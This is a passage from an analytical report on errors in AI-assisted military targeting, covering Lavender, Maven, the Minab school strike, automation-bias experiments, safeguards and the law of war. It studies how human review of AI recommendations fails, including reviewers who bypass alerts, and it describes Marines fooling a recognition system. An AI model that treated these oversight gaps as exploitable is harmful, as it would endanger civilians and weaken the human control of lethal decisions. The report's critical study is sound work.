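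Wrong labels can also affect the choice of threshold. Stanley and colleagues set their model's threshold to give false alarms on 10% of the negative scans in a separate validation set. When they mislabeled training scans from the largest manufacturer but kept the validation labels correct, the model's detection rate for that manufacturer was 90%. When the validation set had the same kind of wrong labels, the rate fell to 52%. The model had flagged dense scans that were wrongly labeled not dense. These counted as false alarms, so the threshold was raised to avoid them. In targeting, civilians labeled as militants would have the opposite effect. Marking them would count as success, so lowering the threshold could seem safe.

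Testing is even harder with positive-unlabeled data, because nobody has confirmed who the civilians are. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) showed in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that the usual performance measures are biased on such data. Correcting them requires the true share of positives among the unlabeled cases and the share of labeled positives that are wrong. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) notes that many published methods are tuned on confirmed negatives, which a real user would not have.

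The NSA's test had these gaps. Its analysts assumed that randomly chosen Pakistani phones belonged to people who were not targets, and they used just seven pairs of phone identifiers to estimate how many couriers they missed. They were also encouraged that the agency had already selected 21 of the top 500 phones for surveillance. This shows that the software's ranking matched some earlier choices, which is useful to know, but those choices could have been wrong.

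If checkers find that 90% of a sample is correctly marked, that is good evidence that about nine in ten people on the whole list are too, provided the sample is random and the checkers use information the software didn't have and apply the legal definition of a target. But the figure may differ for the people the military then strikes. Suppose a list has 27,000 members and 3,000 civilians, and officers can locate 20% of the members, who are hiding, but 40% of the civilians, who have no reason to hide. They would find 5,400 members and 1,200 civilians, so 82% of the people they could attack would be members.

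### Quotas and feedback

Lavender's threshold reportedly moved when officers needed more targets. Lowering a threshold brings in more members as well as more civilians, but the balance between them gets worse. With the same 500,000 people and invented rates for three thresholds, the list might change like this:

| Threshold | Members marked | Civilians marked | Precision of the whole list | Precision of the names just added |
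|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (60% detection, 0.2% false alarms) | 18,000 | 940 | 95% | 95% |
| Middle (90% detection, 1% false alarms) | 27,000 | 4,700 | 85% | 71% |
| Loose (97% detection, 5% false alarms) | 29,100 | 23,500 | 55% | 10% |

The last column matters most to an officer who has run out of names. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 20,900 people, of whom only 2,100 are members. More than half of the people on the whole list are still members, so anyone who judges the new names by the list's average will greatly overestimate how many of them are members. A test at the strict threshold would not reveal this.

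The results of strikes can then feed the errors back into the training data. In the earlier example, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were mislabeled rescuers. Suppose the military strikes 1,000 people drawn at random from the resulting list, whose precision is 72%. It kills 720 members and 280 civilians, 160 of them rescuers, and records all 1,000 as dead militants. When engineers add these records to the training data, 480 of the 3,000 examples are wrong, and the error rate rises from 10% to 16%. By the same calculation as before, the average rescuer's apparent chance of being a militant rises from 17% to 21%.

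One round makes only a modest difference, because the old labels dilute the new ones. If precision stayed at 72% through many rounds, the share of wrong examples would approach 28%. It would probably go higher, since each round makes the software more likely to mark rescuers. Quotas would speed this up by adding names from the bottom of the list, where most of the errors are.

Predictive policing is the best-studied case of such a loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) models a system that sends officers where it expects crime and learns from the crimes they find. The system can keep sending officers back to the same neighborhoods whatever the true crime rate is. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the problem but did not remove it. Changing how the system used its inputs did remove it, so such a loop is not inevitable. Targeting could be worse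 in one respect, since police officers have to observe a crime before they record it, whereas a military may record a dead man as a militant because he was on the list.

Feedback can also correct a model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that feedback loops may perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias, depending on their type. If investigators had identified the 280 civilians and engineers had entered them as civilians, the software would have gained the examples it lacked, including 160 correctly labeled rescuers. That would require identifying the dead, often under rubble in territory the attacker doesn't control. There is no public information on whether Israel has ever retrained Lavender on the results of its own strikes, so feedback of this kind remains a risk that follows from the method, with no documented military case.

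## Do human reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

Experiments only partly support the common presumption, which Dorsey (2025) describes in *Proportionality under Pressure*, that errors in a decision-support system are not critical because human oversight can correct them. Armed forces usually answer worries about wrong recommendations by pointing to the officer who approves each strike. In experiments, people often follow wrong advice even when the correct information is on the screen in front of them, though how often varies greatly between studies. Even a very careful reviewer may approve the target if everything they can see comes from the same wrong record.

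Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite having seen it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, such as when an officer approves the mislabeled storehouse while looking at a photograph of fish crates on its loading dock. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the software did not flag it, such as when an officer overlooks a playground beside a target because no warning appeared.

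Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the early research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. In a 2012 review, Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled a few medical studies and found that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. At that rate, doctors who got 20% of cases wrong on their own would get about 25% wrong with the bad advice.

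### Six missed events and six wrong directives

Some individual experiments found much larger effects. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes one in which 80 students flew simple simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving circle while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others.

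Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong directive, students followed it 65% of the time, and almost a quarter followed all six wrong directives. Checking would have required only a glance at another part of the screen and no expertise.

The students followed the aid even though they guessed that it was right only about 82% of the time. The true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

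Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They got about eleven more events right when the aid was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. This is an argument for decision aids, but the comparison counts all mistakes equally, and a wrongly approved strike is usually much worse than a late one.

Professional pilots also followed false warnings. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely warned of an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running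 would be safer. The pilots could state the right procedure but did not follow it, so a military's description of how its officers review targets is weak evidence of how they do it under pressure.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to targeting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

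People changed their answers 23% of the time. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change an answer because of its advice, with a predicted rate of 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people who know more understand its limits. The differences are modest, and a change was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

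Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time and the comparison group 11.6%. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but a similar relative gap. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest that their training may be the reason.

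Skill may explain part of the gap. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about the same as chance. Someone who can do the task has more reason to keep their answer when given conflicting advice than someone who is guessing.

The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and 4.6% when they were told testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the descriptions were accurate. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and the cadets could not know that. Israeli officers who heard that Lavender was 90% accurate in a sample check might have responded the same way, regardless of the check's quality.

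In the easier rounds, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 9% of trials. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 65% in Skitka's experiment because it seems to cover all 1,592 easy trials with AI advice, including many in which the advice was right or matched the person's first answer. The rate would have been higher if the researchers had counted only the trials in which wrong advice contradicted a correct answer.

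The survey's advice was also wrong about half the time, and more reliable software may lead to more automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Better software can still reduce the number of wrong approvals. Suppose one system is wrong about 10% of its targets and wary reviewers catch 60% of these errors. Then 4% of all its recommended targets are wrongly approved. If a better system is wrong about 2% and its complacent reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, 1.6% are wrongly approved. But the improvement comes from the software, and the reviewers now catch errors in only 0.4% of the targets, down from 6%.

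### Experienced reviewers and language models

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

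The fall partly reflects the help that correct suggestions gave, so it overstates the damage that wrong suggestions did compared with working alone. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high for a product in use. But a target list could plausibly open with a run of correct entries too. If it begins with air bases and radar stations that any officer would recognize, the officer may be less suspicious of an obscure storehouse further down.

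Language models can mislead professionals too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which doctors who used a language model for diagnosis showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. Fluent, confident text might make the problem worse than a score alone would, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

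It is uncertain how well these results apply to target review. Shoker and Dorsey point out in *Testing the Limits* that companies mostly evaluate their models in controlled, static settings, without the command structure, pressure and pace of a military operation. A doctor can also examine the patient or order another test, while a target reviewer may have only the target folder.

### Which remedies worked?

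Skitka's second experiment tested several possible remedies on 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. The students received one of three kinds of training, and the aid again gave six wrong directives:

| What the training told students | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, because people tend to over-rely on such aids and make these two kinds of error | 2.59 |

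Only the training about automation bias clearly helped, but it did not reduce errors of omission, and students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The difference between "could" and "must" was small enough to be due to chance. Adding the word "verify" to every directive made no difference, which suggests that a reminder on an approval screen may not make officers check.

Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors of omission or commission either. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they were not checking full-time, but the second person to approve a target usually has other work too. Skitka mentions research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. If each reviewer relies on the other, two reviewers may catch few more errors than one.

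Experiments on holding people accountable have produced mixed results. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, except among students held accountable. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that holding professional pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots may already feel responsible for their flights, which would leave less room for improvement. The effect must also depend on what superiors hold reviewers accountable for. A superior who demands more targets, as one Israeli officer described, gives reviewers a reason to approve doubtful ones.

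According to Kahn and colleagues, research suggests that explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. Design works best when it makes users think critically and verify the output independently. In targeting, an explanation may repeat an error in the target list. If the software explains that it recommended the storehouse because the building is listed as naval storage and stands beside a pier, the officer doesn't learn whether the listing is still true.

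Making people decide before they see the advice is appealing because it makes them form their own view. All the participants in the aircraft surveys did this, and most kept their first answer. But the surveys had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order mattered. Deciding first would also be more work for targeting officers, who would have to judge each site from the underlying evidence instead of a finished recommendation.

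### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23 a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew members. On April 2 another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to automated settings.

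A British inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Any automated classification can fail this way. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* explains that a decision aid's rules cannot cover every condition, and that the aid may give misleading suggestions in situations its designers did not foresee.

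The Patriot cases are often used to illustrate automation bias, and the crews' training and default settings fit that reading. But the British inquiry also thought that the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. If so, the battery would have received no friendly signal, and the crew would have had less evidence that the machine was wrong than Skitka's students, who had working gauges. A more skeptical crew might have waited, but if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

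### Too little trust in the machine

People can also make fatal mistakes by rejecting correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead.

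Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) cites several studies which found that people penalize algorithms more heavily than humans for making errors. In the nine-country survey, people were more willing to follow a human analyst than an algorithm when both were well tested, but they preferred the algorithm when both were still in testing.

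Distrust alone would not make target review much safer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, and a skeptical officer rejects 10% of the list without being able to tell wrong targets from sound ones. On average, the officer will reject two wrong targets and 98 sound ones, leaving 18 wrong targets on the list. Some extra caution is still reasonable, because rejecting a sound target often causes only a delay.

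People can also ignore a correct warning and accept a wrong recommendation for the same target. Commanders reportedly did both when they bypassed the alerts about old intelligence and approved the strike in Minab.

### Seventy-two seconds per decision

By 2024, the stated goal of the army exercises with Maven was a thousand targeting decisions an hour, according to Artificial Bureaucracy. That is one every 3.6 seconds. If twenty soldiers share the work evenly, each has 72 seconds per decision:

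20 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 decisions = 72 seconds

If two soldiers have to examine each target, each soldier has 36 seconds per target. Both figures assume that all twenty soldiers do nothing else and never take a break.

This was a goal for exercises, and some of the decisions may have been simple, such as dismissing a false detection. Decisions in the Iran war were probably slower. Shoker and Dorsey give a figure of roughly 1,000 targets a day. At that rate, twenty people working 12 hours each would have about 14 minutes per target, but the actual number of reviewers is not public. One Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, which is shorter than any of these times, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably incorrect.

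An average is also a poor measure of how reviewers divide their time. If the twenty soldiers spent 30 seconds on each of 950 easy decisions, they would have 14 and a half minutes for each of the other 50. This is a sensible way to work if they can tell which 50 are doubtful. The storehouse had a full folder and exact coordinates, so it would probably be among the 950 that get 30 seconds each.

Evidence that slower review helps comes from the air operations center that directed strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Artificial Bureaucracy summarizes a study by John Fyfe, an American officer who served there, of how the center handled urgent targets. The British officers who led some of the shifts worked under more restrictive rules of engagement and methodically reconsidered the risks before approving a strike, while the American leaders pressed ahead. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire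 incidents and no significant collateral damage.

This comparison is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of time. The British rules may have excluded the riskiest targets before anyone reviewed them, and the British leaders may have been more cautious regardless of how much time they had. Luck could also explain a clean record. If one strike in 100 caused a friendly-fire incident and the British-led shifts carried out 50 strikes (both numbers are invented), they would have had about a 60% chance of no incidents. Fyfe's observation that British officers in charge held operations back many times is better evidence, because it describes people using the extra time to intervene.

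He was also writing about urgent targets, for which a few more minutes can bring new information, such as a second look from a drone. A reviewer who spent ten more minutes on the storehouse's folder would get no new information unless they looked outside it.

### A careful reviewer with a wrong record

Skitka's students could have avoided every error by looking at their gauges. The people who reviewed the Belgrade target had no comparable source to check it against, so even a careful reviewer with only their materials would probably have approved it.

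We can tell biased review from uninformed review by asking what the reviewer would have decided with the same evidence but no recommendation. Suppose the storehouse's folder contains a recent photograph of fish crates and a refrigerated truck with a company's name on it. An officer who would have rejected the target on this evidence, but approves it because the software ranks it highly, is showing automation bias. If the newest photograph instead shows only a roof and a pier, an officer could study it for an hour, with no software involved, and still approve the strike, because the photograph doesn't show what the building stores.

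Minab is harder to classify, because the evidence existed but the reviewers may not have had it. Artificial Bureaucracy argues that nobody was going to search the web for the school at a thousand decisions an hour. Automation bias includes failing to seek contrary evidence, so it would cover an officer who had the time, tools and authority to search but trusted Maven's recommendation instead. If the officer had only a minute, a closed network and instructions to check only that the folder was complete, the term would not apply, because the officer's superiors, or whoever designed the procedure, had made the search impossible.

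Better reviewers help more when more of the target folders contain evidence of the mistake. Suppose reviewers receive 100 wrong targets, and only 20 of the folders contain such evidence. If reviewers made errors of commission at the same rates as Skitka's students, they would catch about seven of the 100 with the ordinary training and eleven with the training about automation bias. Perfect reviewers would catch 20. If 80 of the folders contained evidence, the training about automation bias would raise the number caught from 29 to 45, and perfect reviewers would catch 80.

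No military appears to have published the proportion of wrong recommendations that its reviewers catch. An inquiry could estimate it by mixing the folders of targets that turned out to be wrong with folders of valid targets, then having officers review them without knowing the outcome or what the software recommended.

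## Can better data and more AI catch the errors before a strike?

Software could probably have caught the error in Minab if officers had used it before the war to compare every target with recent images and public sources. Reviewers need evidence of a mistake to notice it, and software is good at finding scattered evidence. How much it helps depends on whether it draws on different sources from the target record, and on what officers have to do when it flags a possible error.

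### The argument that AI would have prevented Minab

Semafor made the strongest version of this argument less than three weeks after the strike, saying AI would be unlikely to make this mistake. Software can compare old and new images pixel by pixel, so it could have detected the new wall and entrance that reviewers missed. An internet search could have found the school.

Some targeting experts want to automate such checks, according to The Decoder. Software would compare targets with a public service such as Google Maps and refer any anomaly to a person. Linking the military's own databases would also help, because it could have put the analyst's 2019 note beside the target record. The software would only have to detect that one source lists a naval facility where another lists a school, not judge whether an attack was lawful.

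If an analyst needs half an hour to compare the images of a site and search for its current occupant, checking 13,000 targets would take 6,500 hours, or about two months for twenty analysts. That is feasible in peacetime, but the results would start to go out of date immediately. Software could repeat the whole comparison every week.

According to Semafor, reviewers commonly sent a target for computer analysis after they had noticed an anomaly, so the procedure relied on people to spot changes that the software was better at finding. Running the analysis on every target would solve this.

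According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the AI system Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. This shows that a military can use AI throughout a campaign without using it to check old records. It doesn't refute Semafor's argument, which is about comparing images and searching public sources.

Knowing about the school also makes it easier to design a check that finds it. A fair test would run the software on all of the first day's targets, using only the images and public data available on February 27, and count how many other sites it flagged. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

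### Alarms that officers ignore

The number of false alarms matters because officers reportedly bypassed the alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike. Suppose 200 of 10,000 target records are wrong. An alert based only on age might go off for 5,000 records, including 180 of the wrong ones. Fewer than 4% of these alerts would point to a real error, so an officer who investigated twenty of them would have almost an even chance of finding none.

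A check that looks for contradictions could do much better. If it flagged 80% of the wrong records and 5% of the sound ones, it would produce 650 alerts, and about one in four (160) would point to a real error. Investigating all 650 at half an hour each would take 325 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for the whole database. An alert that shows a school's website is also harder to dismiss than one that gives only the age of a photograph.

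These rates are invented, and the real ones would depend on the public sources. Over thirty Iranian schools reportedly share the Minab school's name, so a search could easily match the wrong one. An enemy could also list a missile depot as a clinic, so a mismatch should lead to an investigation rather than automatic removal from the target list.

Missing information is a bigger problem. Comparing the Belgrade target with the three maps would not have revealed the error, because none of them showed the embassy there. Somebody would have had to include the diplomatic list in the search. Public maps and business directories would also be little help with a list of people like Lavender's, because they don't show whether a man has left Hamas or given his phone to his brother.

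Linking databases can spread errors as well as corrections. Software that counted each copy of the embassy's old address as a separate source would have rated that address as more likely to be correct.

### Maven's accuracy and the Kabul strike

The Pentagon figures that Livingstone cites, about 60% accuracy for Maven against 84% for human analysts, date from 2024. Image recognition has probably improved since then. Even the older software could have been a useful second check if it made different mistakes from the analysts.

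Unfamiliar conditions can sharply lower an AI system's accuracy. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines fooled a system trained to recognize Marines. Some turned somersaults, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree. Ordinary differences might also cause errors, even when no one is trying to deceive the system. A model that learned to recognize schools from busy playgrounds could miss a school photographed during a holiday.

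The most relevant of the newer evaluations is classified. Inspectors completed it in February 2026, and it covers how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven, according to the Department of War Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). (The Department of War is the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025.) In June the inspectors began following up on the evaluation's open recommendations. Maven has also been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. No newer comparison with human analysts appears to be public.

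Better object recognition would not necessarily have prevented the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Crootof attributes the strike to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret facts to fit what one already believes. The operators took ambiguous information as evidence that their target was legitimate. The driver they were following worked for an American aid organization, and the containers in his car probably held water.

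In the Kabul strike, software could have correctly identified a car, a man and some containers without correcting the operators' belief about what the man was doing. It might, however, have spotted children near the car before the operators fired. Unlike in Minab, there was no old building record to compare with a map. A colleague assigned to argue that the man was harmless might have helped more than software.

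### What happens to the time saved?

Commands can use faster software to check targets more carefully or to attack more of them. GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson thinks it is becoming harder to verify or cross-check the results as the process speeds up.

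Suppose 2% of the original 1,000 daily targets are wrong, or 20 a day. If new checks halve the error rate but the command handles 5,000 targets a day, the number of wrong ones rises to 50. The error rate would have to fall to 0.4% to keep it at 20. Semafor compares military AI with self-driving cars, which it credits with far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but it also says automation could cause deadly errors at scale. Cars can be compared by accidents per mile, but no military regularly publishes its wrong strikes per thousand.

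US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in the first 38 days of the Iran war. If Maven can really process 5,000 targets a day, it could process 340 in under two hours. The software's speed therefore probably did not limit the number of strikes over the campaign as a whole, and officers might have been able to check targets more carefully without striking many fewer.

### Safeguards and the errors they would stop

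Several of the most useful safeguards need little or no AI:

| Safeguard | Error it could stop | Error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date on each record | A building changed use after the last check, as in Minab | The record was wrong from the start, as in Belgrade |
| Source tracking for each field | A guess passes for a measurement, or staff count one report twice | The named source is mistaken |
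| Mandatory vetting | A command skips the intelligence agencies to save time | All the agencies rely on the same old data |
| Second source with separate data | The target list and no-strike list share a stale entry | Neither source has recorded the change |
| Random audits | A kind of error that triggers no alert | A wrong record outside the sample |
| Separate civilian-harm review | Target analysts overlook signs of civilian life | The reviewers start from the target's label |
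| Corrections sent to every copy | One tool keeps an entry that another has corrected | Nobody has found the error |

An expiry date works only if it has consequences, which the age alerts before Minab apparently lacked. A stricter system would automatically take expired targets off the list and require a commander to sign for any exception. It would also require new evidence for any renewal. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine, the military continued to revalidate the school as a target after the analyst's concern in 2019. If each revalidation had reset the expiry date, the record would never have expired.

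Mandatory vetting is more practical before a war than during one. Checking 13,000 records every two years would mean checking 26 per working day, or slightly more than one session's work if each session covers twenty targets, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest. The full database is presumably much larger, so the agencies might need to hold several sessions a day or start with the riskiest sites. They would also need extra staff when planners add hundreds of targets shortly before an attack.

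Source tracking means recording who entered each piece of information, when, and how they knew it. It would have supplied the warning missing from the Belgrade folder. These records need consistent terms for certainty, because "probable" may mean 60% to one office and 90% to another. In 2022 the Pentagon told the Joint Staff to standardize those terms. The Department of War Inspector General (2026) found that the resulting work may not meet the intent of that instruction, a conclusion the Joint Staff disputed.

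The military should also record what the software contributed to each target. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that a senior US official said AI had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. Without such a record, investigators can't tell whether the targets Maven recommends are wrong more or less often than others.

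Random audits could estimate the missing error rate. If auditors checked 300 randomly chosen records and found six wrong, the rate would be around 2%. If they found none, it would probably be below 1%. The auditors would need evidence from outside the folders. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* notes that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a pause could not have saved the children in Minab, but it might prevent further strikes based on equally old records.

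### The civilian-harm review and its lost staff

A separate review is valuable because its staff look for signs that a target is civilian, while target analysts mostly look for signs that it is military. A study of more than 2,000 incidents, cited by Crootof, found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. The experts who conducted it also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often. Greater care may explain both trends, but so could changes in the missions.

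The Pentagon had begun to build such reviews into its procedures. Its 2022 action plan called for "red teams", whose members challenge a plan from outside and look for mistaken identifications. Central Command, which later struck the school, already had some experience with this safeguard. It had included red-team analysts and specialists in the civilian environment in the targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, its strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026).

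In May 2026 the Inspector General reported on how the Pentagon had carried out the plan, which contained 133 actions under 11 objectives. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. By the deadline at the end of September, it had fully completed none. Slow hiring and weak oversight had caused delays before the new administration took office. In February 2025, senior officials proposed eliminating or shrinking much of the program. The defense secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but many offices had already stopped work.

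The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a shared civilian-harm reporting database that was due in October 2025. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which provided commands with specialists and training, shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. That is a cut of more than three quarters by the Department of War's own figures, though the department describes it as about two thirds.

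The Inspector General warned that the department might not be complying with the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires, and recommended a plan to ensure compliance. The Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that the department needed such a plan.

In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. Their testimony is informed, but it concerns American operations in general and can't show that a full team would have found the school.

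AI could do some of the missing staff's work. Before the center lost most of its people, it developed a Maven map layer that shows civilian surroundings and a prototype AI assistant that analyzes information about them. In an Army exercise, staff using the assistant validated this information in 97% less time. The annual report gives no accuracy figure. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the result and that saving time does not necessarily improve accuracy. The exercise would have been more informative if the organizers had hidden some mislabeled schools in the data and counted how many staff found with and without the assistant.

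Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, by a former member of the center's staff, proposes using software to help keep no-strike lists up to date. Such a list might have shown the Belgrade embassy at its new address. The article argues that militaries collect far more data on enemy forces than on civilians. It found no dedicated Pentagon funding for AI to protect civilians, although the department's 2026 budget for AI was over $13 billion. The center did build some prototypes, but it now has few people to develop them.

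### Changes since Minab

The military has since adopted part of Semafor's proposed remedy. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September 2026 summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened its review of targets before a strike.

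These changes address the right problem and are probably an improvement. But there are no public figures on how many targets the new checks have flagged, how many of those were wrong, or how many wrong targets the checks missed. It is also unclear whether an officer must resolve a warning before approving a target. If not, commanders in a hurry could bypass the warning too.

Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school, an officer may remove the building from that day's target list, but the database will still list it as a naval facility until the responsible office changes the record. In the meantime, another command could retrieve the same wrong entry, perhaps with a tool that lacks Maven's new checks.

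Letting software rewrite these records by itself is risky because a false match could relabel a missile battery as a school. It would be safer for Maven to automatically send a correction request to the responsible office and mark the record as disputed in every connected tool until someone resolves it.

The aging MIDB database makes it difficult to use AI to catch errors. GAO found in 2020 that the database could not use machine learning or automation. The DIA intended its replacement, MARS, to detect anomalies, but MARS was still an experimental demonstration at the time. Many of the hundreds of tools connected to MIDB would need expensive changes to take full advantage of MARS. GAO also found that the DIA had no comprehensive plan for consulting the organizations that would use MARS, and some of them did not know whether their feedback had any effect. The Office of the Director of National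 Intelligence accepted GAO's recommendation to make sure the DIA produced such a plan.

Even if MARS were finished, copying old records into it would not by itself correct their labels. If the DIA copies a record that labels a school as a naval facility, the new record will contain the same error and may have a new date that makes it look recently checked. The transfer is a good opportunity to compare each record with current evidence, provided the DIA records the date of the last real check separately from the copy date.

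## What does the law of war require before a listed target is attacked?

The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, even if a defense secretary cuts the staff who review civilian harm. Most published legal analyses of the Minab strike conclude that US forces probably broke this rule. Some former military lawyers think that conclusion was premature, because officers are allowed to rely on official intelligence unless they have a reason to distrust it.

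### Distinction, doubt and precautions

The most detailed version of the rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Its basic rule is distinction, which allows attacks on combatants and military objectives but not on civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 52, a military objective must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that this wording requires assessing what the object is at the time of the attack. The storehouse stopped being a military objective when the navy moved out for good and the fishing cooperative moved in, even though the database still listed it as naval storage.

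Article 50 of the protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about the person's status. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects, but only for those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as schools and houses.

Article 57, on precautions, requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an operation. Whoever plans or decides on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its commentary on the protocol that "feasible" means practicable or possible in the circumstances of the attack. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*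 (2026), what is feasible depends on the information, time and technical means available.

The presumption of civilian status does little to protect a mislabeled building, because an officer who reads "naval storage" in an official record may not doubt it until someone checks the record. For errors in target lists, the duty to verify is therefore the most important of these rules.

### Which rules bind the United States, Israel and Iran?

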